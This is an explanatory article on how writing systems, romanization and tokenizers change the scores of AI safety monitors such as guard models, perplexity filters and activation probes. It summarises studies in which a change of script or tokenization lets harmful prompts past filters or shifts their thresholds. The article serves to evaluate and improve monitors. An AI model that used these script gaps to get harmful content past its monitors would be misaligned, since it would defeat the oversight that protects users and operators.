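# How writing systems and tokenization affect AI safety filters and monitors

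## Scripts, tokens and the three kinds of safety monitor

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use automatic monitors to check for harmful requests and replies. A monitor scores text, or a model's internal state, for risk and raises a flag when the score is high enough. The same request can get one verdict in Bengali script and another in Latin letters. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy figures for 2,049 prompts in both forms, which imply that the safety filter PolyGuard changed its verdict on at least 19% of them. The two versions of each prompt are supposed to contain the same words in the same order, but they differ in their letters and in how software cuts the text into pieces before a model reads it.

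### Scripts and languages

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Devanagari (for Hindi, Marathi and Nepali), Arabic or Ge'ez (for Amharic). Several languages can share a script, and one language can use several scripts. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for computer characters, gives examples of both in *Unicode Script Property* (2025). Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian all use Cyrillic, though each uses a different subset of its letters. Japanese uses four scripts at once, and Turkish switched from Arabic script to Latin. Datasets therefore often tag a text with one code for the language and one for the script, so "hin_Deva" means Hindi in Devanagari and "urd_Arab" means Urdu in Arabic script.

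In a 2015 draft of the same document, the Unicode Consortium added that a script normally shares no signs with other scripts, except by accident, common descent or borrowing. A Hindi word in Devanagari and the same word in Latin letters have no characters in common, so a program that only compares characters won't match them.

Serbian is commonly written in both Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand one another, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of Arabic script. Speakers of Bangla, Hindi, Urdu and Arabic also often type their languages in Latin letters, a practice called romanization. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages to one Indian maternal health service were in Latin letters. Romanization differs from code-mixing, which combines words of two or more languages,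 although the two often occur together.

Informal romanization is also messier than a second official alphabet. Roman Urdu has no fixed spelling, and *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) gives "kia", "kya" and "keeya" as three spellings of the word for "what". Kabir and colleagues point out that romanized Bangla drops the difference between long and short vowels and writes several consonants as "s". Romanization can also make the language itself hard to identify. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts, but *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) notes that in Latin letters they share both their characters and many of their letter sequences.

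### From characters to tokens

Computers store characters as numbers. The Unicode standard gives each character a number, its code point, and the usual encoding, UTF-8, turns each code point into between one and four bytes. An English letter takes one byte. A Cyrillic or Arabic letter generally takes two, and a Devanagari, Bengali, Khmer or Ge'ez letter takes three. The Hindi and Urdu word for "what" shows how far this can stretch a single short word:

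| Written form | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| kya (Latin letters) | 3 | 3 |
| کیا (Urdu, Arabic script) | 3 | 6 |
| क्या (Hindi, Devanagari) | 4 | 12 |

The Devanagari form needs four code points because the vowel sign and the sign that joins the two consonants each count as a character.

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. The model receives each token's position in that list instead of the characters themselves. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a script that was rare in the tokenizer's training text may break into many short tokens, down to single bytes. The count also depends on the tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that romanizing the same text lowers the number of tokens on older tokenizers and mostly raises it on tokenizers built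 for Indian languages.

### What each monitor reads and where it sits

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and it is generally much smaller than the model it protects. It takes in the user's prompt, the main model's response, or both. Some guards return only a label. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. Others return a probability that the text is harmful. An input guard decides whether a request reaches the main model, so it cannot detect harm that appears only in the response. An output guard checks the response itself. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents an output guard that gives each token of a response a probability of being unsafe, which lets the operator cut the response off partway. A guard model has its own tokenizer, which may differ from that of the model it protects.

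Monitors built on token probabilities need no examples of harmful text. A language model reads a text from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. Averaging the surprisal over all the tokens and taking the exponential gives the text's perplexity. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A perplexity filter usually screens prompts before they reach the main model, because strings assembled to defeat safeguards are expected to look unlike ordinary writing. Perplexity measures how unusual a text is to a given model, which is only indirect evidence of harm, since plenty of harmless text is unusual too. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a benchmark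 of Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, in which perplexity per token was far higher on romanized text than on text in the native script.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model holds for every token while it processes a sentence, and developers train the probe on them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. It multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the products to get one number per token, then averages those numbers over the whole text. A standard function turns the average into a score between 0 and 1. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation and can run on every token while the model is still working.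 *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares this with monitors that read text, which can inspect a finished reply before the user receives it but require more computing and add more delay. A probe has no tokenizer of its own, so it depends on how the monitored model divides the text into tokens.

Large developers combine these parts. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, Anthropic's earlier arrangement used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the newer arrangement, a probe on the activations of its model Claude screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a stronger stage. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues tested a related cascade there. The probe settles cases with very low or very high scores and sends the rest, fewer than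 10% of the total, to a language model. If a harmful request gets a very low score from the probe because of its script, the stronger classifier never sees it and can't correct the mistake.

### Thresholds and errors

A system needs a threshold to act on a score, and the monitor flags any message that scores above it. Suppose a monitor gives four unsafe messages the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five safe messages 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three unsafe messages and passes the one at 0.4. Its miss rate, the share of unsafe items it passes as safe, is 25%. It also flags the safe message at 0.7, so its false-positive rate, the share of safe items it flags, is 20%.

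Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error can increase the other. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses two of the four unsafe messages, a miss rate of 50%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one unsafe and one safe message. The unsafe message scores higher in all but two of them (0.6 against 0.7 and 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.9.

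An evaluation needs all three numbers. A monitor that never flags anything in some language has a perfect false-positive rate there. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, accordingly ask evaluators to publish both error rates for every language, next to a measure of ranking that does not depend on the threshold. (Two of the three work for a company that builds moderation systems.)

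Developers choose a monitor's threshold using a particular collection of text, then apply it to all the text the monitor processes afterwards. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for instance, have thresholds that make them refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Such a rate is an average over the whole collection. If most of the text is in one script, the refusal rates for other scripts may differ greatly from the average.

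### Script as a hidden variable

For a monitor, a hidden variable is a factor that changes its score, is not what it is meant to measure, and is rarely recorded in its evaluations. Script is a plausible candidate. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey, cites evidence that a simple linear rule can separate a model's token representations almost perfectly by script. A classifier that uses those representations could therefore pick up script even if nobody intended it to.

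Good benchmark results do not rule this out, as a study unrelated to script shows. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested guards and probes on cases of rule-breaking, such as a company that keeps personal data for 400 days when the rule requires deletion within 90. Removing the rule or swapping it for another did not change the detectors' accuracy. This is unsurprising for some of the guards, which never receive the rule. But one guard that does receive it could correctly cite the position of the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, and still barely changed its verdict when the clause became permissive. The detectors relied on something in the description of the case, which ordinary accuracy figures had not revealed.

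Evaluations often don't test different scripts, or don't make clear which script they used. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) reports that three widely used multilingual benchmarks, XQuAD, IndicQA and MLQA, contain no romanized text. Leaving it out can change which models look best. *Script Sensitivity* (2026) found that only two of the top five models on native-script Sinhala were also in the top five on romanized Sinhala. The Hindi portion of Multilingual HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detection, is in Latin letters. When Sabadin and colleagues ran a keyword list with its Hindi entries in Devanagari over that portion, it flagged nothing, hateful or harmless. A reader who saw only the label "Hindi" would probably blame the list's coverage of the language, but the script mismatch was enough to produce the result.

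The opposite mistake is just as easy, because other things change along with the script, most obviously the training data. Guard models learn mainly from English and a few other languages with plenty of data, and developers often use machine translation to produce examples in the rest. A monitor that does badly on Khmer script may have been trained on very few labeled Khmer examples, in which case it would do badly however the tokenizer split the words.

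Translation quality affects the test as well as the training. Kabir and colleagues produced their romanized prompts with a translation model and did not check them by hand. If a conversion garbles a harmful request, passing the garbled text may be correct, but the evaluation will still record a miss. Even a faithful conversion may be more regular than what people type on their phones.

Monitoring also depends on comprehension, because a model has to understand a text well enough to judge it. Khullar and colleagues had language models sort health messages by urgency, where safety depends on reading the message correctly. They used GPT-4o to translate 453 mostly English prompts into six South Asian languages, each in native script and in Latin letters. Scores on the romanized versions were 5.4 points lower on average, on a 100-point measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers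 also converted real romanized messages into native script, which raised the score of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, from 70.5 to 78.0, close to its 78.2 on messages originally in native script. So most of the gap comes from the written form rather than the medical content. It is less clear why the written form matters. The models may handle the tokens that romanized words produce badly, or they may have seen too little romanized text in training to understand it. The conversion may also have standardized irregular spellings.

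## How a tokenizer splits different writing systems

Before training a language model, developers build its tokenizer's vocabulary, a fixed list of text pieces called tokens, from a collection of training text. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which gives the longest tokens to the most common letter sequences in that text. This usually favors English.

### Byte-pair encoding

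BPE starts with the 256 possible byte values as its vocabulary, so at first every text is a string of single bytes. It counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in the training text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces that pair with the new token throughout the text. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developers chose in advance, about 50,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

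Suppose the training text contains "what" ten times, "at" four times, "when" three times and क्या, the Hindi word for "what", twice. The developers allow three merges, and a merge can't join the end of one word to the start of the next.

| Round | Pair merged | Occurrences | Tokens in "what" | Tokens in क्या |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | w, h, a, t | 12 single bytes |
| 1 | a + t | 14 | w, h, at | 12 single bytes |
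| 2 | w + h | 13 | wh, at | 12 single bytes |
| 3 | wh + at | 10 | what | 12 single bytes |

The English word ends up as one token and the Hindi word as twelve, none of which is a complete letter. Three of the four characters in क्या begin with the same two bytes, but even that pair, the most common Devanagari one, occurs only six times. A fourth round would merge it and still leave the word at nine tokens. To split new text, the tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them, so "hat" becomes "h" and "at".

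This kind of tokenizer can represent any text in any script because the single bytes stay in its vocabulary. Some other tokenizers start from whole characters and use bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary, which is called byte fallback. Without either method, a tokenizer has to replace an unfamiliar character with a generic "unknown" token, so the model gets no information about which character it was. Bytes preserve the text but make the token sequence longer. For example, a Telugu letter missing from the vocabulary becomes three tokens.

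WordPiece, an alternative to BPE, also merges pairs, but it ranks them by the number of times the pair occurs divided by the product of the counts of its two parts (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*). This favors pairs whose parts rarely occur apart. In the example above, "a + t" would score 14/(14 × 14), or about 0.07. Two of the Devanagari bytes occur only twice each, but always together, so they would score 2/(2 × 2), or 0.5, and merge first.

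A third method, Unigram, instead starts with a very large vocabulary that includes every word in the training text. It then removes entries until it reaches the target size, keeping those that make the training text most probable. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared BPE and Unigram across 97 languages. Both needed far more tokens for some languages than for others, and BPE needed slightly fewer overall.

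### Scripts that write vowels as marks

Before BPE merges anything, most tokenizers cut the text into chunks that roughly correspond to words, and BPE cannot merge across chunks. GPT-2's rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. This works for English, but in abugidas (scripts such as Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil and Thai), most vowels are marks attached to a consonant. Unicode classifies many of these marks separately from letters, so the rule cuts the word wherever one appears. For example, it splits नेपाली ("Nepali"), which has three consonants and three vowel marks, into six chunks.

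Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, came across the problem while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali. The tokenizer produced more than four tokens per Nepali word, and adding more Nepali text, which they had assumed would help, made no difference. They then trained tokenizers on mixtures ranging from 5% to 95% Nepali. Over that range, the number of tokens per word changed by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% when the rule also accepted vowel marks. The letters-only rule sets a minimum of 4.67 tokens per Nepali word on their test text, however much training data is used.

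With equal shares of English and Nepali, the letters-only tokenizer needed 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the corrected one needed 1.58. For Tamil, the figures were 6.85 and 1.77. The correction raised English token counts by about 2%, because Nepali words now took up some of the vocabulary. The rule affected all 17 abugidas examined, but not Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text. Ordinary modern Arabic prose is barely affected because it leaves out most vowel marks, but a fully vowelled sentence broke into 6.5 times as many chunks.

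GPT-4o's tokenizer already has this fix, but Regmi and colleagues found the letters-only rule in 63% of the popular text-generation models they could classify on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Many of those models may never process an abugida, so the 63% doesn't measure how much harm the rule does. Correcting the rule isn't always enough. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer accepts vowel marks but still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which the researchers attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text.

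### Fertility

The usual measure of fragmentation is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Studies differ in which words they count. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, translated a set of English prompts by machine and divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number of words in the English original. This gives the cost of expressing the same content in each language. They measured it for the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse:

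| Language (script) | Qwen2.5, tokens per English word | Aya Expanse, tokens per English word |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin (Chinese) | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Amharic (Ge'ez) | 5.16 | 8.06 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 5.34 | 3.93 |
| Telugu (Telugu) | 8.19 | 9.19 |

A Telugu prompt therefore takes nearly eight times as many tokens as a Mandarin prompt with the same content in Qwen2.5, though a typical character takes three bytes in both scripts. The ranking of languages by token count also depends on the tokenizer. Hindi takes slightly more tokens than Amharic in Qwen2.5 but less than half as many in Aya Expanse.

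Other studies divide the token count by the number of words in the language being tokenized. Regmi and colleagues measured 1.26 tokens per word for English and 6.57 for Nepali with Qwen2.5's tokenizer. Nepali took 10.97 with GPT-2's tokenizer from 2019 and 2.32 with GPT-4o's. *The African Language Tax* (2026) tested 11 tokenizers and found that Amharic and Tigrinya, both written in Ge'ez script, take 6 to 10 tokens per word on most of them but only 2.8 on Gemma 4's. The improvement does not extend to N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa, which takes 8.7 to 10.9 tokens per word on all 11.

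Writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script can greatly change the number of tokens per word. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* measured 3.00 tokens per word for romanized Nepali with Qwen2.5, less than half of what Regmi and colleagues found for Devanagari. With Gemma-2 the difference is much smaller, 2.72 against 3.13. The two studies used different texts, so the comparisons are approximate. Converting the romanized text to lower case reduced the number of tokens by 13% to 14%. The romanized Nepali study also found that the tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 split all 1,000 of its test texts identically, so the Qwen2.5 figures probably also apply to Qwen3Guard, which is built on Qwen3.

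The basic weakness of fertility is that no definition of a word works for every language. Arnett and colleagues cite a single word in Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus." Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words. For such scripts, Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counts tokens per character instead, which gives 0.37 for Thai with Gemma 3. Gubler warns against comparing that number with a tokens-per-word figure. It is safer to compare several tokenizers on one language, or to count the total tokens in translations of the same text.

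According to Gubler, Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for equivalent content. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap for many languages. Gubler found that an average token of Hindi text covers 9.3 bytes with Gemma 3's tokenizer, compared with 1.7 with GPT-2's.

Vocabularies have also grown, but their contents matter as much as their size. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a vocabulary of 164,000 entries, used about 42,000 different tokens on Gubler's Chinese sample, compared with 6,500 for GPT-2. Across all the languages tested, however, its tokens covered fewer bytes on average than those of Gemma 3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

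### Why some languages need more tokens

A tokenizer that serves many languages learns from unequal amounts of text in each, but this does not fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, with the same amount of text and matching vocabulary sizes. The languages still differed widely in how many tokens they needed for the same translated sentences.

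The researchers then looked for features that predict the differences. At a vocabulary size of about 65,000, the overlap between the training text and the test text accounted for 24% of the variation, the average length of the tokens in use accounted for 17%, and the proportion of spaces accounted for 16%. These shares overlap, so the three features together accounted for 30%. Script, grouped into Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic and other, accounted for 11%.

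Latin-script languages needed more tokens than languages in Cyrillic or in the "other" group. The researchers suspect that spacing is the reason, since a language with many short words gives the tokenizer fewer opportunities to merge. The result suggests that Latin script has no built-in advantage in BPE. When a shared tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Latin text, the more likely causes are the mix of training data and the rules for splitting words, both of which developers control.

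Changing how much the training text overlaps with the test text helped little. Training the tokenizers on translated text from the same sources for both languages reduced the number of tokens by only about 1%. Giving each language its own vocabulary size and allowing merges across spaces both worked better. The study did not train any language models, so its results don't show whether these changes improve how well a model handles the text.

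### Does fragmentation make a model worse?

Several studies have found that models do better on text their tokenizers split less. *LAMB* (2026), a study of models for Latin, compared 12 tokenizers and found that lower fertility correlated with higher scores on identifying parts of speech (−0.94) and recognizing names (−0.80). But a tokenizer that splits Latin words less has often been trained on the same text as the model, and that overlap alone could explain the higher scores. The study's own model, whose tokenizer was trained on different text, had the highest fertility of any model built specifically for Latin, yet performed best.

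Romanized Nepali is another counterexample. Of the three models fine-tuned in that study, Gemma-2 split words the least and had the worst scores. Models differ in too many other ways for such comparisons to isolate the tokenizer's effect.

Training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers is a better test. Regmi and colleagues trained small models on English and Nepali, one with the letters-only rule and one with the corrected rule. They compared the models in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on the number of tokens. With the same number of training tokens, the corrected version did 4.4% better on Nepali, partly because each of its tokens covered more text, so it trained on more text overall. In a third run, the letters-only model trained on the same text as the corrected one, using 59% more computation, and still did 0.65% worse.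 Each condition had only one training run, so a difference that small could be chance.

The effects were much larger in a test on classification, which is closer to what a guard model does. Manodnya and De Nardi (2026), in *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail*, trained a small model from scratch to label social media posts as positive, negative or neutral. They compared ordinary BPE with a method that first divides words into written syllables, and used BPE for English in both cases. The syllable method raised the overall score (macro-F1) from 0.68 to 0.74. Nepali gained 26.7 points out of 100, Urdu and Arabic 8 to 10, and Hindi about 5, while English hardly changed.

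Those gains probably overstate the effect of segmentation. The model also used information about syllable types and was trained to predict them, which suits the syllable method better than BPE. It was trained on fewer than 14,000 posts, whereas a guard model built on a large pretrained model has trained on far more fragmented text and has had more chance to adapt to it.

### Splitting the same text differently

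Researchers can also change the tokens without changing the text or the model, because most strings have several valid segmentations. With the small vocabulary in the earlier example, "what" could be a single token, "wh" and "at", or any of three longer sequences. The tokenizer always produces the single token, which is the word's canonical tokenization. The other four are non-canonical and almost never appear in the model's training data. The Hindi word has only one segmentation, since none of the merges apply to it.

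Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, used this method on three models in 27 languages, 18 of which are written in Latin script. The six tasks covered school mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. The researchers kept each prompt's wording but split it again, either into single characters or into a segmentation picked at random from all the valid ones, each equally likely. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that models cope well with such changes in English.

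| Model | Average score, canonical | Relative loss, random | Relative loss, character by character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's average score fell from 64 to about 49, a relative loss of 23.7%. Its mathematics scores fell most, by 27.5% with random segmentation and 48.7% with character-by-character segmentation. Larger models lost somewhat less. In one reading comprehension task, random segmentation lowered the score by 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and by 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

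New segmentations are usually longer, and the extra length might be what lowers accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this on a set of science questions, using only segmentations up to 5% longer than the canonical one. They conclude that the losses largely persist, though their figures vary a lot between languages. English accuracy went from 88.0% to 87.9%, and French rose slightly. Arabic fell from 78.3% to 73.0% and Hindi from 66.9% to 62.5%. Hungarian, which uses Latin script, fell further, from 78.9% to 71.1%. So moving token boundaries can lower accuracy without adding much length, but script does not determine by how much.

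Ghosh and Jyothi also report that languages with more fragmentation lose more accuracy. Accuracy generally fell as they split the text into smaller pieces. They then tested whether questions with more tokens per word were more likely to go wrong after the random split, controlling for whether the model had originally answered them correctly. The effect was in that direction in all four languages for which they give figures, but it was strong only in English and Chinese and weak in Basque and Italian. Because this test compares questions within each language, it only indirectly supports a claim about differences between languages.

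The main results leave out the languages with the most fragmentation. Qwen's canonical tokenization already splits Bengali, Gujarati, Armenian, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu almost character by character, which leaves few other ways to segment them. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid segmentations in Qwen3 and about 10⁶⁰ in Gemma 3. Splitting Gujarati science questions character by character lowered Qwen3's score only from 54.3% to 52.8%, while Gemma 3's fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Qwen3's normal Gujarati input is already split almost this way, so its smaller drop isn't evidence that it handles Gujarati more robustly.

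The experiment also has limited relevance to a working monitor, which normally receives canonical tokens. A model trained on Telugu has seen Telugu in its usual fragments, whereas the random segmentations were unfamiliar in every language. The losses in the table therefore measure how much a model depends on its usual token boundaries, not how much better it would understand Telugu if the tokenizer kept Telugu words whole. The result applies more directly when developers change a tokenizer after training, because the model then receives familiar text in unfamiliar pieces.

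Altered segmentation also affects the model's internal state. Ghosh and Jyothi represented each sentence by the activations at its last token and searched for its translation among sentences in another language. Both kinds of altered segmentation made matching less accurate, and Thai was the most sensitive language. A probe's score could therefore change with the segmentation even when the text is identical.

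To try to fix this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each split in up to 30 different ways. Accuracy also improved across the other languages. The best version raised it from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random segmentations, but the relative loss from random segmentation barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Repeating the canonical version of each question 30 times also raised accuracy on canonical text to 81.2%, so most of the improvement came from additional training. Varied segmentations helped a little, since repetition alone increased the relative loss to 9.4%. For a monitor, this kind of training seems likely to improve accuracy modestly without eliminating sensitivity to token boundaries.

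### Splitting lowers probability

The way a tokenizer splits a string also affects the probability a model gives it. An ideal model would give the string the same probability however it was split. Lesci and colleagues measured how far real models depart from this ideal. They couldn't just compare strings in the vocabulary with strings outside it, because BPE selects common strings, which are more probable anyway.

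Their solution uses the order in which BPE adds tokens. If developers stop at 32,000 merges, the string that would have come next is very similar to the last one admitted and is left out only because of the arbitrary cutoff. The researchers continued merging past the cutoff to see which strings would have followed. They then compared the model's predictions for strings on either side, allowing for the gradual trend in the ranking. A sudden drop at the cutoff is the effect of being left out of the vocabulary.

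In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and an estimated −10.60 for those just outside. The difference of 2.88 means that splitting a string makes it about 17 times less probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The difference did not shrink during training, and in the smallest model it grew after an early dip.

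These models were all trained on English, and the largest was small by current standards. The strings near the cutoff were also nearly common enough to get their own token, unlike most words in a rare script. The factor of 17 therefore can't be used to correct for a Telugu word being split into eight tokens. But the experiment shows that when a monitor scores text by its surprisal, part of the score can come from the tokenizer's vocabulary rather than from anything unusual in the text.

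## Shifted scores and lost discrimination

If writing systems had no effect on a monitor, a message would get the same score in any script. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, define this property, script invariance, for software that grades translations, and the definition carries over to monitors. If s(x) is the score of a text x, script invariance requires

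s(π(x)) = s(x)

for every conversion π that rewrites x in another script without changing its content. Informal romanization often fails the last condition, because different words can end up spelled the same, and a changed score may then reflect lost information.

Serbian comes close to meeting the condition, because its Cyrillic and Latin alphabets correspond almost letter for letter. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian to look for script invariance inside Google's Gemma models. The study took 30 sentences in both alphabets and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, to list the features active at the end of each sentence. Overlap was the number of features two sentences share, divided by the number active in either. The same sentence in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for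 unrelated sentences. In the smallest model the figures were 0.50 and about 0.42, so the script mattered nearly as much as the content. In the largest they were 0.65 and about 0.21. This is a small sample from one family of models, but it suggests that larger models come closer to script invariance without reaching it.

### Two ways to fail

A monitor can violate script invariance and still be useful. In a score shift, a change of script moves the scores of harmful and harmless text by the same amount, so their ranking stays intact and only the threshold is wrong. If the change instead brings the two sets of scores closer together, the monitor has lost discrimination.

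The table shows a hypothetical monitor whose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Its developers set the threshold at 2 using English text.

| Text | Mean score, harmful | Mean score, harmless | AUROC | Caught at threshold 2 | False positives at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Script B | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.98 | 31% | 0.02% |
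| Script C | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 50% | 16% |

In English, the threshold is one standard deviation below the harmful mean, so with normally distributed scores, 84% of harmful messages score above it. It is also two standard deviations above the harmless mean, so 2.3% of harmless messages score above it too. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is 0.98.

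Script B lowers every score by 1.5 compared with English. At the same threshold, the monitor catches only 31% of harmful messages, although it still ranks them above harmless ones as well as it does in English. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores the English rates exactly.

No threshold does this for Script C. Raising it to 3 reduces the false positive rate to 2.3%, but the monitor then catches only 16% of harmful messages. If the threshold is lowered to 1, the monitor catches 84% of them but also flags half of all harmless messages.

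When an evaluation mixes scripts, a shift in scores can look like lost discrimination. If half the test messages are in English and half in Script B, the AUROC over the whole set is about 0.955, lower than in either script alone, because a harmful message in Script B outscores a harmless English one only 86% of the time. A test set labeled "Hindi" that contains both Devanagari and romanized text could have this problem. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) separates the two effects by computing one AUROC within a group and two across groups, each comparing harmful examples from one group with harmless examples from the other. A high AUROC within the group and a low one across groups indicates a shift.

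### Why rescaling cannot restore a ranking

Developers can do more to a score than move its threshold. They can stretch it, compress it or convert it to a probability. None of these changes helps with Script C, as long as they preserve the order of the scores. The proof follows from the definition of AUROC:

1. Let the harmful texts have scores a₁, …, aₘ and the harmless texts b₁, …, bₙ. AUROC is the share of the m × n pairs in which aᵢ > bⱼ, with each tie counting as half.
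2. Let g be any strictly increasing function. Then g(aᵢ) > g(bⱼ) exactly when aᵢ > bⱼ, and g(aᵢ) = g(bⱼ) exactly when aᵢ = bⱼ.
3. Every pair therefore counts the same after the change as before it, and the AUROC stays the same.

*When, Not How Much* (2026), a paper on forecasting, uses the same argument and notes where it stops applying. If each group gets its own function g, the ranking within each group stays the same, but the ranking across groups can change. A separate correction for each script can therefore repair a shift.

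Separate thresholds also have a limit, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes with ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing a group's threshold moves the monitor to a different point on that group's curve but doesn't change the curve. In the example, the monitor catches only 16% of harmful Script C messages at a 2.3% false-positive rate, so equal error rates at that false-positive rate would mean catching only 16% of harmful English messages too.

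A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at the low false-positive rates that operators need. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset for a monitor of AI agents. With its threshold set to keep false positives within 5%, the monitor caught 64% of the cases it was meant to find.

### Both faults in working systems

Watermark detectors show a clear case of shifted scores. They look for a statistical pattern that a language model's operator hides in its output to make the text recognizable as machine-made. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking methods in eleven languages and four scripts. They set one threshold for all languages from a pool of text without watermarks. With one method on a Gemma model, the detector caught no watermarked text in any language,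 even though its average AUROC was 0.986. A separate threshold for each language raised detection to 79.9%. For a different method on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, where the average AUROC was 0.900, separate thresholds raised detection only from 38.9% to 41.1%.

Changing the language can shift scores even when the script stays the same. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a model handled a request automatically only if its confidence met a threshold. With the same threshold for each language, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones, though all three languages normally use Latin letters. In an exploratory test, the threshold that kept errors to at most 5% of handled requests ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, with English at 0.52.

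The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested had both shifted scores and poor discrimination. Its threshold was 0.5, but its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. In French it missed 54% of implicitly hateful sentences and flagged 42% of harmless look-alikes. In Portuguese it missed 25% and flagged 58%. Since its AUROC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, changing the thresholds would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

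The same study found three guard models close to chance on romanized Hindi, each with an AUROC of 0.54. Individual native speakers had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of 0.92, so the text was readable. But the test had no Devanagari version of the sentences, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the script.

### A controlled test with translation scores

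Salvin and Hingmire ran perhaps the cleanest test of the two faults so far by changing only the script. They studied COMET, which scores a machine translation by comparing it with the original sentence and a human translation. COMET is not a safety monitor, but the comparison is useful because, like many guard models, COMET is a multilingual language model that reads tokens and produces a score.

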